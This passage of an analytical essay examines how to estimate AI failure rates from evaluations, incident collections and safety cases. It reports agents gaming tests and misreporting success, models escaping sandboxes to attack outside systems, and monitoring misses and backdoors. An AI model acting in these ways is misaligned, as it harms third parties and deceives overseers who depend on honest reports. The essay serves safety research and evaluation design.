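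The list is still useful for its intended purpose. One well-documented case can refute the claim that a kind of proxy is safe, and a varied collection helps designers recognize mistakes they might make themselves. Any percentage calculated from the list, such as the share of examples involving simulator bugs, describes which failures people noticed and submitted. The 19.3 percent that Karwowski and colleagues reported for simulated environments at least had a known denominator.

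Newer collections are far larger but have the same limitation. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 unverified reports from public posts by users of AI agents and uses a language model to categorize them. Only 217 reports, or 6 percent, are labeled "reward hacking", while 43 percent are labeled "overeagerness". The model rated 121 reports as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and about 79 percent as negligible or minor.

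These are shares of complaints, not of uses. People seldom post about an agent that did what they asked, and they are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than about a slightly misleading summary. Severe failures could therefore make up much less of all failures than the 3.4 percent in the collection. An increase in monthly reports could mean that agents were getting worse, that more people were using them, or that complaining about them had become popular.

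Evaluators sometimes know the total number of runs but deliberately leave it out. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 cases from its capability evaluations but omits some of the cheating attempts METR found there. This selection helps readers study serious cases, but calculating a rate would require the full set of runs. In 25 of the collected incidents, the agent both overstepped its bounds and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs.

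Datasets for training cheating detectors are even less suitable for estimating how often agents hack. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) uses a dataset of 3,632 hacked runs and 2,352 clean successes. Hacks make up 61 percent of these runs because the dataset's creators told the agents to hack.

### A spoiled test and a harmed person

A cheating rate is the share of runs in which a model cheats, and it can be very different from the effect of cheating on true reward in a single run. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, recounts an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. The model o3 hacked the game's environment in 88 percent of its runs, and the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36 percent of 123 runs. But o3 never won a game fairly. If the true reward is a fair win,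 o3 would have earned nothing whether it cheated or not, so hacking did not reduce its true reward.

Such cheating distorts the measurement, because an evaluator who looked only at the results would think that o3 could beat Stockfish. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which discusses tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes cheating that can make a model look more capable than it is in an evaluation from the same behavior in deployment, where it may hurt someone.

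AISI looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted systems. Every model it analyzed tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the testing software. More capable models were not consistently more or less likely to cheat. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the language model that reads the transcripts may miss some attempts. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, so asking them would not have been a dependable way to find the missed attempts.

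One of these tests was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model kept working on it and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and came close to causing real harm, but did no damage. A percentage of cheating runs would count this case the same as a quick web search for the answer.

In other tests, agents did affect outsiders. Faisal describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. This could be counted as 1,200 misbehaving agents or as one incident, and Vaid's results on how cheating spreads favor counting it as one. *OpenAI's Astra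 alignment claims are dubious* argues that the improvements OpenAI later reported for its Astra model were largest in areas related to that incident, and that comparable misbehavior persisted in more realistic environments. If so, average misbehavior fell mostly because of improvement on a part of the test set chosen in hindsight.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is unusual in reporting how many transcripts the company searched. It examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, all by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access.

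| Search | Transcripts | Incidents found | Incidents per transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations with possible internet access | about 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Wide search, including many other kinds of run | about 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first because it includes many more transcripts, most of which probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. Even the first rate may be too low for someone planning another cybersecurity test. The best denominator for that purpose would be runs that were connected to the internet and had a reachable target. The wide search is still useful because it found no further case of similar or greater severity, which makes it less likely that many others went unnoticed.

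Records of ordinary use come closest to measuring how often users are harmed. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents from a public dataset and the traffic of Zhang's own organization, Transluce. Severe misrepresentation of success and severe evasion of monitoring each occurred in around 2 percent of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the conversion was complete.

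At a rate of 2 percent per session, most regular users could still run into the problem. If sessions were independent, a developer would have a 64 percent chance of at least one severe misrepresentation in 50 sessions. But some projects and ways of working probably lead to more misreporting than others, so sessions are unlikely to be independent, and the cases may be concentrated among fewer developers.

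Not all of these sessions cause harm below baseline. A developer who spots the missing test loses a few minutes and may still finish sooner than without the agent, while one who doesn't may ship a broken program. Telling these cases apart would require knowing what happened after the session and how the same work would have gone without the agent.

The link between gaming tests and hurting people is plausible but has hardly been measured. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about settings with higher stakes. Vaid offers some evidence that the habit carries over. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no earlier submissions. But both problems were tests, which are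 much more like each other than like a hospital or a power grid.

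## What average results and single-case results support in a safety argument

A developer who wants to release a model has to use test averages and recorded failures to argue that the model will be safe in a setting where it has not yet run. Engineers in hazardous industries write such arguments down as safety cases, a practice that began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". This claim is about a particular system in a particular setting, but most of the evidence about AI models consists of averages, so the argument needs extra premises to get from the averages to the claim.

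### From an average to one case

The most tempting inference runs from a good average to a safe deployment:

1. On the cases in the test, the system did no harm on average.
2. The cases in this deployment resemble those in the test.
3. Effects vary little from case to case.
4. Therefore, the system will do no harm in this deployment.

If the cases do resemble each other, the average over the deployment should be harmless too, which is enough for a claim about the deployment as a whole. A claim about one user's case also requires that effects vary little relative to the average effect. If the average effect is a gain of 1 unit and the standard deviation between cases is 0.2, at most 4 percent of cases can end up worse off, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the standard deviation is 1, nearly half of cases can end up worse off.

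Rare disasters can occur even when the standard deviation is tiny. If 9,999 prompts in 10,000 gain 1 unit and the remaining one loses 5, the standard deviation is only 0.06. To conclude that nobody will be harmed, the developer needs a limit on the worst case.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, defends the premise that tests resemble use. Anthropic observed no major, safety-relevant change in its earlier models' behavior between internal testing and high-stakes external use. Faults that appeared after release, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hard-code answers to tests, had generally appeared in testing too. This is decent evidence about faults common enough for someone to notice. But even before release, a different sample of situations gave a different picture. Vending-Bench 2, an evaluation not designed to measure alignment, revealed mildly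 concerning behavior that Anthropic would not have predicted from its core alignment tests.

The opposite inference starts from a bad average:

1. Optimizing this kind of proxy does harm on average over some population of instances.
2. This deployment belongs to that population, and nothing known about it sets it apart.
3. Therefore, the expected effect in this deployment is negative.
4. Therefore, the system will do harm in this deployment.

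The claim about the expected effect follows from the premises, but the prediction of harm in a single case does not. If optimizing a chatbot produces a gain of 0.5 on nine prompts and a loss of 6 on a tenth, the mean effect is negative, but a prediction of harm on a randomly chosen prompt would be wrong nine times in ten. A developer who had to treat all ten prompts alike should still leave the chatbot unoptimized. If she could recognize the tenth prompt and exclude it from the optimization, the average effect would be +0.45. A negative average is therefore a good reason not to optimize, and an even better reason to find out which cases cause it.

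### From one failure to a rate

A recorded failure supports one conclusion firmly and another hardly at all:

1. The system did harm in this instance.
2. Therefore, it is false that the system never does harm.
3. Therefore, the system does harm often.

Some safety arguments make claims so strong that a single case would refute them. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published framework in which the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. One novel attack would refute that claim, however well the system had performed on average.

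How strongly a single failure counts against an estimated failure rate depends on how many times people have used the system. Suppose a developer estimates the rate at one in a million. If that were right, the chance of a failure in the first 100 requests would be only about one in 10,000, so finding one would be good reason to doubt the estimate. A failure in the first 100 million requests would be no surprise, since the estimate implies about 100 of them.

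Investigators can sometimes learn more from a failure by replaying it. In one of the four break-ins that Anthropic examined in September 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed the episode with the transcript edited to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. This makes an innocent mistake about the surroundings a less convincing explanation, and such a mistake would have been the main reason to expect better behavior elsewhere. The replay does not show how often the model would act this way in ordinary use.

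### One deployment, many populations

Any inference from an average to a deployment depends on which population the deployment is treated as part of, and every deployment belongs to many. Suppose a company wants OpenAI's o3 to speed up its machine-learning scripts. That job fits three categories for which METR's counts give o3's hacking rate, which was 0.7 percent on software tasks in general, 30 percent on machine-learning research problems, and 100 percent on the single task of speeding up a fine-tuning script.

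Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but narrower classes provide less evidence. METR's single task is closest to the company's job, but a rate from one task could reflect a quirk of that task. The narrowest possible class contains only the company's own job, which o3 has never attempted.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem remains even if we treat probability as a degree of belief about this one job instead of a frequency in a class. Someone who forms a degree of belief must still decide which facts about the job to take into account, and different facts lead to different numbers. The estimated effect can even change sign, as when the chatbot helps students on average but harms those who need financial aid.

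Knowing what causes the failure is a better guide to which rates apply than how broad the class of problems is. The higher rates come from problems where o3 could see the whole scoring function. Those rates are the relevant ones if the company's job also has a visible automatic score, but much less so if an engineer will judge the finished script. This is a judgment about how hacking happens, and statistics alone do not settle it. A safety argument should state the judgment as a premise, because otherwise it is hidden in the choice of benchmark.

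### Overall and case-by-case guarantees

Statisticians have worked out how far an overall guarantee falls short of a guarantee for each case. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who gives each patient a likely range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 points. The method has 95 percent marginal coverage if the range contains the true result 95 percent of the time on average over all patients. It has 95 percent conditional coverage if this also holds among patients with each combination of age, family history, symptoms and so on.

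Ranges can achieve marginal coverage even if they are wrong for every patient under 25, as long as older patients' ranges are right often enough to compensate. Coverage of 90 percent could also mean 100 percent for four fifths of patients and 50 percent for the rest.

A doctor can get marginal coverage by checking how far past predictions missed and making new ranges wide enough to cover most of those misses. This works for any distribution of patients and outcomes, as long as the new patient comes from the same population as the old ones. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that a method guaranteeing conditional coverage for every possible distribution must give ranges of infinite expected length to almost all patients whose exact combination of features is not expected to recur. Such ranges are useless to the patient. Without assuming that similar patients respond similarly,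 the doctor can't rule out that this patient will respond quite differently from everyone like them.

A natural compromise is to require 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to get this is to make the ranges wide enough for 99.5 percent coverage overall. Then only 0.5 percent of ranges are wrong, and even if all the errors fell on one tenth of the patients, they would affect 5 percent of that group. Barber and colleagues prove that no method that works for every distribution can do essentially better than this.

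The same arithmetic applies to an AI system's failures:

failure rate in a group ≤ overall failure rate / the group's share of cases

If a group makes up one in 1,000 users and a developer knows only the overall failure rate, that rate must be one in 100,000 or lower to guarantee that the group's failure rate is at most 1 percent. The overall rate puts no useful limit on the failure rate for a single user among 100 million.

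Developers can get more than an average guarantee if they name in advance the groups they care about. Barber and colleagues show that useful guarantees are possible for limited families of groups, such as sets of patients who resemble one another, although the ranges have to widen as the family gets more complex. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), much of the later work pursues relaxed guarantees of this kind. Other research guarantees coverage for the particular training data used, rather than on average over possible training data, but these guarantees still average over new cases.

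The theorem concerns prediction ranges. Unlike the doctor, a model developer can measure a failure rate directly by running the same prompt thousands of times, but she can't do this for prompts that nobody has thought to try. In its February report, Anthropic expects narrowly targeted faults, such as a backdoor that someone plants by poisoning the training data, to be "especially difficult to catch". With a backdoor, one phrase changes the model's behavior while every similar prompt looks fine, and an assumption-free guarantee would have to cover such abrupt differences.

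### A million prompts, one model

A test with a million prompts samples many tasks but only one system, which is enough for some purposes. If each request has an independent one in a million chance of failure, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in a million requests, and a billion requests will produce about 1,000 failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a model may look safe in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate how likely each query is to produce the behavior, and use the highest of these probabilities to forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested.

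Training puts other faults into the weights, so every copy of the model has them. Suppose one training run in 100 produces a model with a serious hidden fault that harms everyone who relies on it. The table compares a case where 100 independently trained models each serve 1 percent of users with a case where one model serves everybody.

| | 100 separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of users harmed | 1% | 1% |
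| Chance that anyone is harmed | 63% | 1% |
| Share harmed if anyone is | usually 1% or 2% | 100% |

The average is the same in both worlds, but only the shared model has a real chance of harming everyone at once. Testing that model on another million prompts may reveal the fault if some of them trigger it, but it won't show how often training produces such faults, because the sample still contains only one training run.

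Developers have few training runs to learn from. The February report lists 19 Claude models, going back to the first. Even if all 19 had been free of dangerous hidden goals, that record would be weak evidence by itself. A process that produced one bad model in seven would still have about a 5 percent chance of yielding 19 good ones in a row, and the oldest models were too weak to be informative about current ones. Anthropic instead argues that Opus 4.6 is close in training and capability to Opus 4.5, which people had used widely without seeing warning signs of such goals. It adds that this kind of argument cannot show in advance that all its future models will be safe. That is right, because the argument depends on how closely each new model resembles the previous one.

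Safeguards can have shared faults too. Anthropic uses Opus 4.5 to look for misaligned actions by coding agents inside the company. In one early test, this supervisor caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks and missed about 17. That rate is consistent with random misses, but also with a supervisor that always misses one particular kind of attack. If the misses were random and the supervisor reviewed every action, a model that attempted five attacks would escape detection on all of them about six times in a million. If the supervisor always missed one kind, a model that used only that kind would escape every time, and so would all its copies.

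### What developers claim

Anthropic's February report distinguishes faults of the whole system from faults that depend on the situation. A model with a coherent misaligned goal would pursue it across a wide range of ordinary interactions. A model with context-dependent misalignment takes on a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of them. This difference strongly affects what testing can establish. In 1,000 random tests, a goal that appears in 1 percent of scenarios has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of going undetected, while a fault that appears in one scenario in 100,000 has a 99 percent chance.

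Anthropic therefore makes a stronger claim about dangerous coherent goals, which it considers Opus 4.6 very unlikely to have. It concedes that its case against context-dependent misalignment is weaker and "depends more on the precise distribution of scenarios we test". It assumes that some rare forms exist undiscovered, and relies on monitoring and other safeguards to contain them. Even the stronger claim depends on the model not hiding its goals during tests, so Anthropic argues separately that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them.

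The same division appears in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The report claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", which is a probability about the system. For context-dependent misalignment, it claims that "expected harm" is low, which is an average and would remain true if the model did serious damage in a few rare situations. This wording seems to me to match the evidence well.

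A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's rating for misalignment risk had risen from "very low" to "low" since February. The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also worsened, retroactively, after Anthropic disclosed a gap in a safeguard classifier that it had missed for eleven months. An assessment made while the gap was open would have been too favorable, no matter how many prompts it used.

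Outside reviewers have accepted some of these arguments and rejected others. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks without an incident are good evidence against faults that show up often, but poor evidence about faults that need a rare opportunity, and sabotage may well be one of these. METR also concluded that a different part of the February report did not adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research as very low.

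Feakins and colleagues argue that too many AI safety cases present a system as safe because its developer could not find problems with it at release. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the case for its safety. Evidence about how a system was built has the advantage that it applies to that system wherever it runs.

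Anthropic offers some evidence from how its models are trained, arguing that its reinforcement-learning tasks are too narrow to encourage a model to seek power. To check this, it had Opus 4.5 rate the tasks for such incentives on a scale from 0 to 100, and none of the tasks the model managed to rate scored above 18. But nobody can yet calculate a model's behavior from a list of its training tasks, as an engineer can calculate the stress on a turbine blade from its design. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It concedes that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

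### Guidance for a single decision

A developer decides once whether to release a given model, and people disagree about what should guide that decision. On one view, she should weigh each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest expected value. Anthropic reasons partly this way. When it chooses which threats to prioritize, it sometimes roughly estimates expected damages, meaning the probability of each harm times its size, summed over all harms. It also judges that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test".

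The main argument for this view is that, before the event, people have only probabilities. No useful system could guarantee the outcome of a particular case without making assumptions. The doctor could do so only by giving an infinitely wide range, and a developer only by building a model that does nothing. Refusing to release a model also harms particular people.

On the other view, high stakes require assurance specific to the system. Suppose a release is certain to bring a benefit of 1 unit but has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of 5,000. Its expected value is +0.5. If the chance of the loss is really one in 2,000, the expected value is −1.5. When the danger lies in a hidden fault of the whole model, ordinary testing may be unable to distinguish these two probabilities, so the calculation depends on a guess. If the loss is irreversible, there are also no later cases in which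 better outcomes could offset it. And the people who suffer it may not be the ones who gained, as with the students who needed aid.

Some of this disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of average. A test result averages over prompts, while an expected value, like the ex ante performance that Marklund and colleagues define, averages over everything the decision maker is unsure about, including whether the test resembles real use and whether this model has a fault that no test has triggered. A model can fail on only one test prompt in a million and still have a low expected value. So someone who decides by expected value also has reason to want evidence about the particular system, because that evidence changes the probabilities.

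The remaining dispute is about what to do when the probabilities are little better than guesses and no more evidence is available. Defenders of expected value would act on their best guess. Those who want specific assurance would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model. The case for requiring assurance is strongest when the possible harm is permanent and little would be lost by waiting.

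## How to design evaluations that measure both

One experiment can estimate both the average effect of optimization and the share of prompts it harms. Estimating the average takes many prompts, though, and estimating the share takes many answers to each prompt, so a limited budget forces a tradeoff between the two.

### Many prompts or many answers

Suppose an evaluator draws m prompts at random from the population she cares about. She holds the optimization pressure fixed and collects k answers to each prompt from the starting model and k from the optimized model. She then scores them all with a gold reward that training did not use, since the training reward cannot expose answers that fool it. The difference between the two models' mean scores on a prompt estimates that prompt's effect, and the mean of these differences estimates the population average. Its variance is

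variance of the average effect = σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mk)

where σ_b² is the variance of the true effects between prompts. Within a prompt, σ_w² is the variance of the difference between one optimized answer and one starting answer.

With pass-or-fail scoring and pass rates near 50 percent, each answer's score has a variance of 0.25, so σ_w² is about 0.5. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the evaluator can collect 10,000 pairs of answers.

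| Prompts (m) | Pairs per prompt (k) | Standard error of the average effect | Standard error of one prompt's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.021 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.064 | 0.02 |

For a fixed number of answers, sampling one answer from each model per prompt gives the most precise average, because a new prompt reduces the variance from both the choice of prompts and the randomness of answers, while another answer to an old prompt reduces only the second. But if both models pass a prompt half the time, a single pair of answers will go from pass to fail a quarter of the time by chance.

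Even with 100 pairs per prompt, the standard error for each prompt is about 0.07. A real drop from 55 to 45 percent would be significant at the 5 percent level only about 29 percent of the time, and detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 390 pairs. Estimating the share of harmed prompts also requires many prompts. If 10 percent of prompts are harmed, a sample of 100 would give that share a standard error of 3 percentage points, even if the evaluator could classify every prompt perfectly.

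New prompts cost money too, especially when someone has to write and check them. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the number of repetitions that gives the most precise average for a fixed budget. Applied to pairs of answers, their formula is

k = √(σ_w²/σ_b² × cost of a prompt / cost of a pair)

With the values above, and a prompt that costs as much as 100 pairs, the best k is about 35.

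In their own data, repetition helped little. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, and on average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by at most 14 percent. But that result applies to a single model's score, where most of the uncertainty comes from how hard the problems happen to be. In a before-and-after comparison, much of that uncertainty cancels, because a hard problem is usually hard for both models.

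Wang gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If an evaluator asks each question once and compares only the total scores, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. If the evaluator compares the models question by question and averages over repeated answers, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends both steps.

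The standard error also depends on which prompts the average is meant to describe. With 100 prompts and 100 pairs each, it is 0.021 for the population the prompts came from but 0.007 for those 100 prompts. Zhou and colleagues found that, in their data, treating all runs as one big sample made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and about twice as wide for the fixed set.

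A set of prompts gives a less precise score when many of them share a source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a benchmark that turns each arithmetic template into many similar problems. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates. With 10 templates, ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

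The textbook correction for clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where V is the number of problems per source and ρ is the correlation between problems from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, so 100 problems from 10 templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones. An evaluator who pads her prompt set with paraphrases has the same problem. She should estimate ρ for the effects of optimization, since optimization can affect two equally difficult paraphrases differently.

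### Counting the prompts that got worse

Counting the prompts with a negative measured effect can badly overestimate the share that optimization harmed. Even if optimization changed nothing, noise would make nearly half of the measured effects negative.

Testing each prompt for significance still produces false alarms. At the 5 percent level, tests on 1,000 unaffected prompts would flag about 50 by chance, half of them as harmed. If 50 of the 1,000 prompts really lost 30 points and the rest did not change, tests with 100 pairs per prompt would flag nearly all of the 50 as harmed, along with about 24 unaffected prompts. About a third of the flagged prompts would then be false alarms. Retesting the flagged prompts with fresh answers would clear almost all of these and require only about 7 percent more answers.

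The worst prompt on such a list usually looks worse than it is, because picking the lowest score tends to pick one lowered by chance (the optimizer's curse in reverse). On average, the worst of 1,000 unaffected prompts with 100 pairs each will seem to have lost about 23 points.

A hierarchical model applies Smith and Winkler's remedy, a prior on the true values, but estimates that prior from all the prompts together. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes the result as a compromise between analyzing each item alone and pooling them all. Items with few observations move toward the population mean, and items with many stay close to their own data. In the simplest version, the corrected effect is a weighted average of the prompt's own estimate and the overall mean. *PEBS* (2026), which applies this method to individual raters, gives the standard weight. In the notation used here, the prompt's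 own estimate gets

weight = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²/k)

Suppose that with 100 pairs per prompt, the measured effects average zero across prompts and have a standard deviation of 0.10 (a variance of 0.010). If sampling noise accounts for 0.005 of that variance, the true effects account for the other 0.005, so each measured effect gets a weight of one half. A prompt with a measured loss of 30 points then has an expected true loss of 15 points.

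These corrected effects are better estimates for individual prompts, but counting them gives the wrong share. If the true effects and the noise are both normally distributed, the same example gives these figures:

| What the evaluator counts | Share of prompts that lost more than 10 points |
|---|---|
| Measured effects | 15.9% |
| Corrected effects | 2.3% |
| True effects | 7.9% |

The evaluator should estimate the share from the model's fitted distribution of true effects. The measured effects are too spread out because of noise, and the corrected effects are too close together.

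A normal distribution may poorly describe the effects that matter most. If one prompt in 1,000 really lost 60 points, the model would attribute half of that loss to chance. So it makes sense to rerun the worst prompts whatever the model estimates.

An evaluator can measure harm more easily in groups she names in advance. If a group makes up 1 percent of traffic, a random sample of 10,000 prompts includes about 100 from that group. With one pair per prompt, the group's average effect has a standard error of about 0.07. Adding 900 more prompts from the group lowers that to about 0.02, and the overall average stays correct if each of the group's prompts gets less weight. She should define the groups without using the answers she will score, because otherwise prompts that were answered well by chance will look easy.

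Hierarchical models also work for groups. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends them when some tasks have far fewer items than others.

### Failures too rare for the test

A test that finds no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. The 95 percent upper limit is therefore about 1 percent. For n trials it is about 3/n, so a limit of one in a million takes 3 million trials. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies within subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 trials involved some group, the limit for that group is about 10 percent.

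How the evaluator divides trials among prompts determines which failure rate the results limit. Three hundred clean answers to one prompt limit that prompt's failure rate to about 1 percent but provide no limit for any other prompt. One clean answer to each of 300 random prompts limits the average failure rate to about 1 percent, though 1 percent of prompts might fail every time. With 10 clean answers to each of 30 prompts, as many as 10 percent of prompts in the population could still fail every time.

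The limit also assumes that the grader detects every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the limit, from 1 percent to 2 percent.

Repeating the same prompt can reveal failures that a single answer misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6 percent rate with single answers but reached only 64 percent with 10,000, so the single-answer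 test missed a difference between the models.

That 74 percent is the share of requests that failed at least once, and many of them may fail only about once in 10,000 tries. Even 10,000 samples can miss rarer failures. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) notes that with n samples per problem, any rate below 1/n will probably look like zero.

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst query in a large deployment from p, the probability that an answer to a given test query shows the unwanted behavior. They can often calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, without waiting for a failure. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p, and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives some reason to expect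 a roughly straight line, and they extend that line to rarer queries.

Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.01 percent, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1 percent. If we extrapolate in a straight line, each further tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −log p by 0.75. The forecast p for the worst query is about 0.6 percent in a deployment of 10,000 queries, 2 percent in 100,000 and 5 percent in a million.

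In tests involving 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores. A developer can use forecasts accurate to within a factor of ten as a warning of trouble, but not to show that a system meets a fixed limit.

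The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behavior, or check their forecasts at the scale of a popular chatbot. The line depends on only ten scores, so a different sample of queries can shift it noticeably.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case in which the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They used real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word.

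They trace such errors partly to tails that are not straight and partly to rare kinds of prompt that are missing from the test set. In one of their constructed examples, specially optimized attacks make up 0.32 percent of prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. A line fitted to the test scores then reflects only the ordinary prompts.

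Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until it matches the forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their main experiments. The risk score then becomes another proxy being optimized, and they recommend checking the result with measurements not used in training.

These forecasts estimate how often a model fails. To learn how much harm optimization did, an evaluator would also need to make the same forecast for the model before optimization.

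### What a reward-model benchmark predicts

Running a full evaluation for every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers often choose one by its benchmark score. The usual score is accuracy, the share of cases in which the reward model ranks the better answer first.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the result of optimization. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies. The correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the gold reward gained by optimizing that proxy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The design yields 90 pairs of gold and proxy rewards, but they all come from the same ten models, so they are far from independent.

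Accuracy on one kind of prompt predicted results on another poorly. For best-of-N on mathematics prompts, results had a rank correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other categories. After PPO, results on mathematics had a rank correlation of only 0.15 even with accuracy on mathematics. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO training. They also found that the benchmark predicted results better when it included more answers per prompt.

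In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, with 1,865 prompts in six categories. On most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. They also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks. The models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the seven sets.

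Even with a correlation that high, evaluators can choose the wrong reward model when two have similar scores. If scores and results are jointly normal, a reward model that scores one standard deviation higher than another also gives the better average result about 89 percent of the time. If the gap is a quarter of a standard deviation, that falls to about 62 percent.

The prediction can be much worse for a given task, because 0.87 is the correlation between two averages. The correlation was lower for IFEval, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, and for PopQA, which tests factual knowledge. A developer with a particular task in mind should look at scores in the closest category. Mathematics scores, for instance, were an especially good guide to results in mathematics and coding. The model with the highest average, 84 percent, scored 97 percent on safety but only 66 percent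 on precise instructions.

The correlation also doesn't show whether selection makes answers worse than the baseline. If every reward model's best-of-16 result had been 20 points lower, the correlation would still be 0.87, because subtracting a constant does not change it. To find out whether selection helps on a task, a developer has to compare the selected answers with unselected ones.

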